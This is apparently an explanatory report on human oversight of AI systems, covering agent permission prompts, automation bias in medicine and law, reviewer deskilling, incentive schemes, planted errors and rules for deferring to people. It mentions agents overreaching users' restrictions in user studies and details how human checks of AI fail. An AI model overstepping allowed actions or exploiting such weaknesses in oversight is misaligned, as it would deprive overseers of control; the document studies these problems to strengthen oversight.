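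In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents worked well when the plan was good and the user stayed involved where necessary while it was carried out. But users easily trusted plans that only seemed plausible, so approving the plan at the start is not enough.

One compromise is for the agent to ask the user to check its work at selected points during the task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared this with asking only at the end. It found that 81 per cent of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks and that tasks took 13.54 per cent less time, presumably because people could correct a mistake before the agent built on it. These figures don't show how many more errors the participants caught.

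Yan tested the opposite approach, in which people set general rules in advance. Thirty-five participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the system still prompted them for most decisions, and they approved 67 per cent of the overreach they saw. They blocked about 40 per cent of all overreach, compared with 59.6 per cent in the group asked to approve or block each action. Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone.

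A third group had help from a model, which handled eight harmless actions by itself and referred the other ten to the participant. The ten included all seven cases of overreach, but participants approved 46 per cent of those cases.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias can lead people to accept a system's suggestion even after reading evidence against it, whereas people who click through prompts may not be reading them. In a related failure, people overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and have since found it in many kinds of work where software gives advice.

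The best-known recent medical experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, singles it out as the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 82.3 per cent of cases when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did so in 79.7 and 19.8 per cent of cases respectively.

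Experience more than doubled the share of wrong suggestions that readers overcame, but the most experienced group still failed on more than half of them. The experiment measures how readers respond to wrong advice, not how often it occurs in a clinic. Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy below its baseline.

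Other experiments have found much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed automation bias "in its purest form" at a rate of about 7 per cent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0 per cent of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of discounting correct advice.

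Supervisors sometimes overrule a system when it is right, so it is hard to judge them by how often they overrule it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges frequently override algorithmic recommendations, and that in one study a subset of judges did better than the algorithm. In laboratory experiments, people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone, so many of their departures from the advice must have been mistakes.

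Overrides can also introduce new biases. A later statistical study found that when judges in Virginia sentenced people with the same algorithmic risk score, their departures from it differed by race. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that the judges didn't have to record their reasons, so nobody could check whether any particular departure was justified.

The record is more encouraging in public administration. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in 2020, where an algorithm scored the risk to the child in each report. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), they found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Hotline workers can check the score against what the caller has said, whereas a programmer looking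 at an opaque command has no similar information to check it against.

Later work supports this view of child-welfare staff. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in which workers had an algorithm's help with some decisions about which reports to investigate. Access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21 per cent. Workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the predictions, and Grimon and Mills calculate that workers and algorithm together would outperform the algorithm alone. The trial measured the overall benefit of giving workers the algorithm, not the share of its wrong scores that they caught.

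*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) analyses Avola, a decision-support tool whose entry in a public register of algorithms stresses that a caseworker has the final say. The caseworker might still approve a wrong recommendation because they believe that software that simply "implements the law" cannot have the faults of a system trained on data. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

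Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis helps explain these mixed results. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve on that benchmark when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. A supervisor who is worse at the task than the system will often overrule it when it is right. But an average over whole tasks can hide cases where the weaker party knows something the stronger one doesn't, as the hotline workers did.

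### What a supervisor needs

In Gaube and colleagues' framework, a supervisor needs information, authority and a feasible alternative to approving. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list by Sterz and colleagues, which adds that the supervisor must not be exhausted, drunk or under threat, and must want to do the job. The supervisor also needs competence and time.

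**Information** that a supervisor needs is often missing from the approval prompt. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had approved something they could not understand from the prompt. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. A supervisor who sees only the script's name cannot catch a dangerous line in it, however carefully they look.

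Competence helped the radiologists, and *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* likewise concludes that young pathologists are the most vulnerable to over-reliance. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that experts over-rely on AI especially when a task is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. Reviewing someone else's work also takes skill. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because the code was not their own.

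Reviewing many requests takes a lot of **time**. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the fullest information, so 100 prompts would take about 27 or 55 minutes. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. But time pressure doesn't necessarily make people defer to the AI more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, it didn't change how often automation bias occurred, though it may have made the resulting errors more severe.

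**Authority** includes being able to overrule the system without undue trouble. The hotline workers needed a supervisor's signature to override a score and still overrode wrong ones, so such a requirement does not always prevent overrides. It may matter more where workers are under pressure from managers who believe the software is neutral, which *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* considers likely in public offices.

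Finally, the supervisor needs **a workable alternative** to accepting the AI's output. In an experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Correcting an agent takes a lot of effort. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that an agent that had gone wrong often didn't recover when they redirected it, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. They then had to review the whole result again, because the agent might have changed something else.

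### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to give supervisors a better prompt. Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 volunteers progressively more help. The first group saw a short description of the agent's action, and the second also saw its exact details. The third received the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth received the same facts as the third, arranged so that one sentence stated the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor.

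| What the volunteers saw | Violations refused | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but the range of uncertainty around the adjusted difference from the plain log included no effect. The statement made no difference to violations that depended on several linked steps. Volunteers approved 7 out of 30 of these with either display.

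An experiment in which six of 12 requests were violations understates the drawbacks of giving supervisors better information when violations are rare. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 requests are violations and people behave as they did in the experiment. Replacing the short description with the fullest display would stop about 31 more violations, but people would also refuse about 580 more harmless requests and, at the median times, take roughly 47 more hours. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for edits to a draft.

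Another common suggestion is to have the system explain its advice. This helps supervisors if the explanation makes mistakes easier to find, but otherwise it may only make the mistakes more convincing. In research that Lumbroso reviews, explanations alone made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was correct. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source they could check or an inconsistency they could notice.

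#### Deciding before seeing the advice

People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own, an effect Mitchell and colleagues call anchoring. A *decide-first* design therefore asks for the person's judgement before showing the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues tested it in 2021 alongside other designs that make users think before accepting advice. Users accepted wrong advice less often with these designs, taken as a group, than with explanations alone. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their acceptance of wrong advice.

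Supervisors who decide before seeing the AI's suggestion can become anchored to their own first judgment instead of to the suggestion. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their initial assessment, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. This fits their low rate of automation bias, but it also means they passed up some correct advice. The experiment cannot show how much deciding first contributed to the low rate.

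Making an initial judgement before seeing the AI's output also doesn't guarantee that a person will look again properly. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed to something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so some of them may have become surer without learning anything new about the image.

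A decide-first design makes supervision measurable. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A hospital that later learns the true diagnosis can then count how often its doctors resisted a wrong suggestion, rejected a correct one, or abandoned a right answer after seeing the AI's result, none of which can be calculated from the override rate alone.

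The drawback of deciding first is that the person has to do the whole task. If the clerk in the invoice example entered every invoice before looking at the system's version, the $10 saving in labour would disappear. Deciding first makes sense when the AI is there to improve accuracy, for example as a second reader of scans, or for a sample of cases used to measure the catch rate. It works badly for permission prompts, because users can't judge a command before seeing it. The nearest equivalent is for users to write down beforehand what the agent must not do, and for the prompt to repeat that restriction when it is relevant.

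User satisfaction is a poor guide for choosing between such designs. Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control under all three arrangements. The group that set rules let through the most overreach, yet its reported sense of control did not differ reliably from that of the other two groups.

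## Why does supervision weaken as the system improves, and what slows the decline?

So far the catch rate has been fixed, but it can fall as a system improves. Suppose the invoice system's error rate drops from 2 to 1 per cent. If the clerk still catches 70 per cent of the errors, the share of invoices that go out wrong halves, from 0.6 to 0.3 per cent. But if errors have become so rare that the clerk now catches only 13.6 per cent of them, the share instead rises from 0.6 to 0.86 per cent.

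A big enough improvement in the system outweighs the decline in supervision. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, fewer than 0.09 per cent of invoices go out wrong even with the inattentive clerk. The danger is greatest when the improvement is modest, and in tasks where a single missed error does great harm.

Supervisors can catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves because their attention fades when errors are rare, their skill fades without practice, or checking brings less reward when there is less to find. Records of missed errors seldom show which of these happened. A clerk who approves a wrong invoice may have stopped paying attention, lost the ability to recognise the mistake, or decided that checking wasn't worth the effort.

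### Attention and skill

The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the first two problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who run automated industrial processes. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. She cited vigilance experiments suggesting that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators who rarely run the process by hand also lose the skills they will need in an emergency. Bainbridge concluded that automation increases the training operators need.

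The falling catch rate in Anthropic's long coding sessions fits her account of attention. Lost skill is harder to measure because researchers have to test people without the system they normally use.

The best-known attempt comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors used to this software did worse without it. They used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

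Nineteen experienced doctors performed the 1,443 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of the 795 before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of the 648 after (22.4 per cent). The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower.

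The study was not randomised, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that seasonal variation, a trend over time or a change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall. Once the software was in routine use, the patients doctors examined without it may have differed from the rest.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less attentively when there were none.

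Other studies are more reassuring. Okumura and colleagues (2025) ran a prospective observational study of AI-assisted colonoscopy and found no decline in detection and no evidence of deskilling. An editorial on their study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result a "reassuring signal", although the researchers accept that only large, long-term studies can establish the effect on patients. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later work of six doctors and found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. With so few doctors, the difference could easily be due to individual talent.

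These findings may all be correct. Trainees can learn what to look for from the software's marks, while experienced doctors have less to learn from them and could lose the habit of searching carefully. So far, the evidence that AI erodes clinical skill is largely one before-and-after comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched the clinical literature and found no other direct evidence.

### Why vigilance costs more as errors become rarer

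Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call the third problem the *human–AI contracting paradox*. A reviewer whose pay depends on results gains little from checking a system that is almost always right, so it costs more to keep the reviewer vigilant as the system improves.

The invoice example gives a simplified version. Suppose the company pays the clerk a bonus *w* for each invoice that goes out without an error. Checking costs the clerk effort worth *e* and catches a share *q* of the system's errors. If the clerk approves an invoice unread, it is right with probability 1 − *p*, so the clerk expects to earn

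(1 − *p*)*w*.

If the clerk checks, the invoice goes out wrong only when the system has made an error and the clerk misses it. The clerk then expects

[1 − *p*(1 − *q*)]*w* − *e*.

Checking is worthwhile when the second amount is at least as large as the first, which requires *w* to be at least *e*/(*pq*). With *e* = $3 and *q* = 70 per cent, the bonus must be at least about $214 at an error rate of 2 per cent and about $4,286 at 0.1 per cent. The company pays this bonus on nearly every invoice, because nearly all of them go out without errors.

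In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalize Bastani and Cachon's finding to reviewers who choose how hard to check, not only whether to check. They prove that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, keeping effort above any fixed level requires average pay to grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, as it does in the invoice example. Random spot checks don't help, because a randomly chosen invoice will almost always be correct, whether or not the clerk read it.

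The argument assumes that the company cannot observe the clerk's effort, and that the clerk knows the error rate and cares only about money and effort. The company also has to find out about missed errors, or it wouldn't know when to withhold the bonus.

The bonus formula also assumes that pay cannot fall below zero, which matters a great deal. If the company could fine the clerk $4,286 for each missed error, the clerk would check every invoice for a fee of about $4.29 and return about $1.29 of it in fines on average, so the company's net cost would be $3. Few clerks could pay such a fine. But a doctor or accountant who might lose a career over one missed error already faces a similar penalty, so the formula probably overstates the bonus needed to keep them careful.

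Better pay schemes can also reduce the cost. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule based only on accuracy, pay must grow without limit as errors become rarer. But for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, their general proof guarantees only that pay grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*. As the error rate falls from 2 to 0.1 per cent, 1/*p* increases 20-fold but its logarithm less than doubles. Their proof also assumes that a single rule must work at every error rate, whereas a company that knows its error rate can design a rule for that rate.

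For instance, the company could pay one large bonus for 1,000 invoices without an error. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a clerk who checks them all has a 74 per cent chance of earning it, and a clerk who checks none has a 37 per cent chance. A bonus of about $8,000 is enough to cover $3,000 worth of effort, and it costs the company an average of $6 per invoice instead of $4,286. But a clerk who checks everything still gets nothing about a quarter of the time, and one who hears about an early mistake has no reason to check the rest of the batch.

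People do seem to work less when a system looks reliable. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people reduced their effort when shown confident AI predictions. But supervisors may not know the true error rate, though the argument assumes they do. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. A clerk who overestimates the error rate will keep checking longer than the formula predicts, and one who underestimates it will stop sooner.

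AI can increase the bonus needed to motivate careful work, even if AI's errors don't become rarer. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only somewhat easier. Suppose careful work takes a worker $10 worth of effort and always succeeds, while passable work takes $6 worth and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The worker will choose careful work if the bonus for success is at least $20, since the extra $4 of effort raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. If AI reduces the effort to $8 for careful work and $2 for passable work, the difference grows to $6 and the bonus has to be at least $30. In the model, a firm may respond by redesigning the job around passable work at lower pay, even when careful work would create more value for the firm and the worker together.

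According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms might respond to the contracting paradox by delaying adoption of a better system, using it unchecked and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the invoice company should stop checking, because a check costs $3 and unchecked errors cost only $1 per invoice on average. The paradox becomes a problem when an uncaught error costs more than about $4,300. Checking is then still worth $3 of effort, but motivating the clerk to do it may cost far more.

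The same summary recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If all the errors fell within a recognisable 5 per cent of invoices, an overall error rate of 0.1 per cent would mean a 2 per cent error rate among those invoices. The company would need the $214 bonus for those invoices and no bonus for the others.

### Planting known errors

Another remedy is to plant errors so that they are less rare. If the company plants known errors in a share *s* of the invoices and withholds the bonus when one gets through, the bonus only needs to be *e*/[*q*(*p* + *s*)]. With planted errors in 5 per cent of invoices and real errors in 0.1 per cent, the required bonus falls from $4,286 to about $84.

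Paying $84 for nearly every invoice is still far too expensive. Yin and colleagues propose a much cheaper scheme, which pays a bonus only when the reviewer corrects a planted error. The bonus must be *e*/(*qs*), or about $86, but the clerk earns it on only 3.5 per cent of invoices. The average cost is $3 per invoice, which equals the value of the clerk's effort. The formula no longer contains *p*, so the cost stays the same however rare real errors become.

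| What earns the bonus | Bonus at 2% errors | Bonus at 0.1% errors | Average cost per invoice at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any invoice without an error | $214 | $4,286 | $4,284 |
| The same, with errors planted in 5% of invoices | $61 | $84 | $83 |
| Correcting a planted error, planted in 5% of invoices | $86 | $86 | $3 |

The company also has to pay for creating the planted errors, and it must remove any that the clerk misses before they do harm.

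Planting errors works only if reviewers cannot tell them from real cases without checking. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to get such errors. The company can alter the AI's output, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce errors that look artificial. Or it can reuse mistakes that the AI made and people later corrected. These are harder to recognize as planted, but the company needs a stock of them.

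If reviewers can spot some of the planted errors, their incentive to check is weaker but doesn't disappear. It depends on how likely they think it is that an ordinary-looking case is planted. If the clerk thinks that chance is 1 per cent instead of 5, the bonus has to rise to about $429 to keep the clerk checking, which raises the average cost to about $15 per invoice. If the clerk can recognise every planted error at a glance, no bonus will make the clerk check the other invoices.

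Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on a task in which reviewers label data used to estimate an average or similar statistic. For the same precision, it cut the budget by about 80 per cent on survey data and about 70 per cent on protein data. These savings also depend on their method of choosing which cases to label. The reviewers were simulated to respond to payments as the theory predicts, so the experiments do not show how real people would behave. In further simulations, the scheme still beat the alternatives when reviewers partly recognised planted cases or responded less strongly to money than expected.

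Planted errors could help real reviewers, unlike simulated ones, stay alert and in practice by giving them something to find. They also let the company estimate its catch rate. With 50 planted errors among 1,000 invoices, a measured catch rate of 70 per cent would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. But the company can only plant kinds of error that it already knows about, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of new kinds than the measured rate suggests.

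### Paying people to think for themselves

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that people accept advice they could improve on when the improvement isn't worth the effort. If a correct answer earns 6 pence and working it out takes effort worth 0.6 pence, it is rational to accept the AI's answer even when one's own would be up to 10 percentage points more likely to be right.

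An experiment with 180 participants tested different ways of paying people to classify distorted pictures. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 pictures. For each one, they saw an AI system's suggestion and confidence level. They could accept the suggestion or classify the picture themselves, which left less time for the others.

One group of 60 earned 6 pence for every correct answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they chose to classify the picture themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, plus a bonus of 6 pence for classifying a picture themselves, but only when the AI's confidence was low.

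| Bonus for classifying a picture oneself | Suggestions accepted outright | Answers correct | Correct where people usually beat the AI | Pictures completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| On every picture | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| Only when AI confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer suggestions outright, but some of this independence was only apparent. In the group with a bonus on every picture, participants chose to classify a picture themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45.4 per cent of the time, compared with 17.3 per cent in the group without a bonus. Some of them had probably looked at the picture and agreed with the AI, but others admitted that they did this for the bonus.

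The targeted bonus worked better, but it raised overall accuracy by only one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small could easily arise by chance, even though it was statistically significant in Holstein and colleagues' weighted tests. Participants offered the bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying the averages suggests that they gave about 15 correct answers in the five minutes, compared with about 16 without a bonus.

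The experiment shows that paying for signs of effort is risky when people can fake them. A bonus for correcting planted errors is harder to exploit, because copying the AI's answer earns nothing. The experiment doesn't test the contracting paradox, since the AI's errors were common.

### Rotation and deliberate practice

Rotation means moving reviewers to other work before their attention fades. At best it restores the performance of a fresh reviewer, which may not be good enough. In Anthropic's test, even the testers who saw the dangerous command early usually approved it. A new reviewer also lacks the context to notice a violation that only shows across several of an agent's actions. Rotation is therefore better suited to invoices or scans, which a new reviewer can judge one at a time.

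Deliberate practice means doing some of the work without the system, an idea that also appears in Google DeepMind's framework for delegating tasks to AI. *The Institutional Window* (2026) uses a model from Singh and colleagues to estimate how much practice people need. In this model, people learn from working on cases where the AI fails, and their skill decays when they leave cases to it. The share of cases they must work themselves to keep their skill constant is

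*d*/(*gp* + *d*),

where *p* is the AI's error rate, *g* is the rate of learning and *d* is the rate of decay. If learning is ten times as fast as decay, people must work 50 per cent of cases themselves at an error rate of 10 per cent, 83 per cent at 2 per cent and 99 per cent at 0.1 per cent. For radiology, *The Institutional Window* puts the share at more than nine cases in ten.

Such shares would leave hardly any of the benefit of using AI. But the figures depend on people learning only from cases the AI would get wrong, and a radiologist surely gets some practice from reading any scan unaided. As long as ordinary cases teach less than failures do, the required share still rises as the AI improves, but the rise may be tiny. If an ordinary case teaches half as much as a failure, cutting the error rate from 2 to 0.1 per cent reduces the average amount learned per case by only about 2 per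 cent.

*The Institutional Window* also cites the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but it isn't evidence of lost skill, because the experiment measured how readers responded to advice, not how well they could read mammograms without it.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) likewise finds that more AI assistance can lower productivity once a model accounts for its effect on skill development. Neither model includes an estimate of how much practice a particular job requires.

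Practice also becomes more expensive as the system improves. When the invoice system makes errors 2 per cent of the time, the company gains only 30 cents per invoice by using it with checks instead of working the old way. Entering 5 per cent of invoices by hand therefore costs an average of 1.5 cents per invoice. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, if the company still checks every invoice, the gain is about $6.67 per invoice, and the same amount of practice costs an average of 33 cents per invoice.

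An organisation can also use this practice to measure skill. A hospital could switch off its colonoscopy software on randomly chosen days and track how many adenomas its doctors find without it. If it also randomly assigned some doctors more of these days than others, it could find out how much practice they need and whether the software caused the decline in the Polish centres.

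## Which cases should be sent to a person?

Checking every invoice means spending $3 on each one, even those that almost certainly contain no mistake. Under selective review, the system settles most cases by itself, and software refers the doubtful ones to a person.

The decision rule already supplies the cut-off. A check is worth making on any case whose estimated probability of error exceeds

*c*/[*q*(*L* − *r*)].

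A check that costs $3, catches 70 per cent of errors and saves $950 per caught error is worth its cost when the chance of an error is above about 0.45 per cent. This section applies that threshold to each invoice separately, rather than to the system's average error rate as before.

Checking only the riskier cases can make a big difference. Suppose the system's 2 per cent average error rate covers two groups of invoices. Nine in ten come from familiar suppliers and have an error rate of 0.1 per cent, while the rest have an error rate of 19.1 per cent. Checking everything earns the company 30 cents per invoice, as before, but checking only the risky tenth earns $2.40, averaged over all invoices. On each familiar invoice, the company saves $3 by skipping a check worth about 67 cents. If the software couldn't tell the two groups apart, selective review would gain nothing.

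Researchers trace the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between a system's accuracy and how often it declines to answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a version in which the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a constant *c* for declining, so the system should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident. The invoice rule is the same, except that it allows for a reviewer who misses some errors.

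### How a system learns to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case sent to a person, but people also make mistakes, often on different cases from the system. If the system is 80 per cent likely to be right about a case and the available person only 60 per cent, the system should handle it. Mozannar and Sontag train a model to make this comparison. In their set-up, the person answers instead of the system rather than checking its answer.

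1. Collect past cases, each with the correct answer and the answer the person gave.
2. Give the model an extra output, "defer", alongside the possible answers.
3. On each training case, raise the score of the correct answer. If the person was also right, raise the score of "defer" as well.
4. In use, take the output with the highest score. If it is "defer", send the case to the person.

Training minimises −log *P*(correct answer) − log *P*(defer), where the second term counts only if the person was right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that a model that fully minimises this loss follows the best possible rule, which is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Suppose the person has an 80 per cent chance of being right and the model's best answer has a 60 per cent chance. "Defer" then gets 0.8/1.8, or 44 per cent, of the total score and the best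 answer gets 0.6/1.8, or 33 per cent, so the case goes to the person.

A simpler method is to train the model alone, estimate how reliable it and the person are, and compare the two. This can waste a model's limited capacity. In one of their examples, the person makes no mistakes on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple model trained on everything fits neither group well, whereas a model trained to defer can leave that group to the person and concentrate on the other. But a model trained this way may be useless on the cases it usually defers, so an organisation can't let it answer them when the reviewers are away.

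*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes extensions to several experts. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a method by Alves and colleagues that takes into account how many cases each expert can handle and that some errors are more serious than others. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most such methods learn the rule once, from labelled cases and recorded human decisions. The rule may therefore go out of date when the reviewers or the cases change.

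### Confident mistakes

All these rules fail when the system is confidently wrong, because the cases that most need a reviewer then look the safest. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) tested a common measure of confidence on two small language models by asking each the same question 20 times and counting how many answers agreed. Agreement was a useful guide on two sets of mathematics problems but nearly worthless on medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, they were right only 79 per cent of the time for one model and 68 per cent for the other.

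A rule that treated unanimous answers as certain would send none of those cases to a person. Larger models probably make fewer such mistakes, but asking a model again cannot reveal a mistake it makes every time.

Reviewing only the referred cases makes this worse, because nobody learns whether the other answers were right. Suppose the error rate is 5 per cent for invoices from one group of suppliers. There is a 36 per cent chance that the first 20 sent for review contain no errors. If the estimated error rate is then set to zero, that group's invoices will no longer be referred, and reviewers will never see the errors that would correct the estimate.

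Saketos and colleagues deal with unlucky starts like this by estimating accuracy as the lowest value that is still plausible given the reviews so far, so their rule keeps referring cases until the evidence is strong. But they assume that experts are always right and that the accuracy at each confidence level never changes. If a supplier changes its invoice format after the referrals have stopped, there will be no new reviews to update the estimate.

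Someone therefore has to review a random sample of the unreferred cases too. Suppose the company handles 10,000 invoices a month, refers the riskiest 1,000, and has the clerk check 5 per cent of the rest, or 450. If the error rate among the unreferred invoices really is 0.1 per cent, the clerk should find about one error every three months. If it is 1.5 per cent, the clerk should find about five a month, and the company is losing an average of roughly $10 per invoice processed. Checking the sample costs about 10 cents per invoice, averaged over all 10,000.

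The company can also use the sample to estimate the total number of errors. Five errors in a 5 per cent sample suggest about 100 among all the unreferred invoices, or about 140 if the clerk catches only 70 per cent of errors. Software should draw the sample only after the system has finished its work, so that the system can't treat sampled cases differently. The clerk shouldn't know which invoices came from the sample, because they may expect those invoices to be correct.

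The company should also keep the system's original answers, because judging the system by its corrected output can hide how often it is wrong. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this *masking*. In his example, a system that is right 67 per cent of the time appears to be right 90 per cent of the time because a reviewer catches 70 per cent of its errors. The system could get considerably worse before anyone noticed.

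### Stakes, reversibility, novelty and value at risk

A 5 per cent sample of unreferred cases will miss any particular one 95 per cent of the time. It can reveal a pattern of small errors but offers little protection against a single disastrous one. Whether to refer a case therefore has to depend on the possible loss as well as the probability of error.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) classifies AI agents partly by how much authority they have and how directly their actions affect the world. Authority ranges from making recommendations, through taking reversible actions that someone approves, to changing things directly. The effects may be confined to a test environment that can be reset, or they may be hard to reverse.

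Imagine a bank whose AI system carries out customers' written instructions. As before, a check costs $3 and catches 70 per cent of errors. The other figures are invented for illustration.

| Instruction | Saved by catching an error | Refer if error probability exceeds | Estimated error probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a $20 fee | $20 | 21% | 2% | Let it run |
| Send $5,000 to a bank that will return it if asked | $200 | 2.1% | 0.2% | Let it run |
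| Send $5,000 abroad with no way to recall it | $5,000 | 0.086% | 0.2% | Refer |
| Send $60,000 as a deposit on a house | $60,000 | 0.007% | 0.05% | Refer |
| Carry out a $300 instruction of a kind introduced last week | $300 | 1.4% | Unknown | Refer |

The two $5,000 transfers have the same error probability, but the bank refers only the one it cannot reverse. For the house deposit, the amount alone is almost enough reason to refer it. To show that the error rate was below 0.007 per cent, the bank would need about 42,000 carefully audited transfers without a mistake. It will rarely have that evidence, so it is simpler to refer every large, irreversible payment, however confident the system is.

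The bank has no record of the system's accuracy on the new kind of instruction, and its accuracy on older kinds may be misleading. The bank could refer every instruction of the new kind to a person until about 210 in a row have proved correct, then start relying on the estimate. It should also add up related payments, since ten $500 transfers to the same new payee put as much money at risk as one for $5,000.

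The bank also has to count its customers' losses. If a wrongly frozen account could leave someone unable to pay the rent, the bank should include that harm in *L* or refer every freeze to a person.

### When there are more referrals than reviewers can handle

If a team can review 100 cases a day and receives 110, its backlog grows by ten cases a day. After 20 working days, a new case waits two days. Delays begin before the team reaches its limit, because cases arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, a reviewer who can handle 100 cases in an eight-hour day returns each case, on average, 24 minutes after it arrives if 80 come in each day, 96 minutes if 95 come in, and a full working day if 99 come in.

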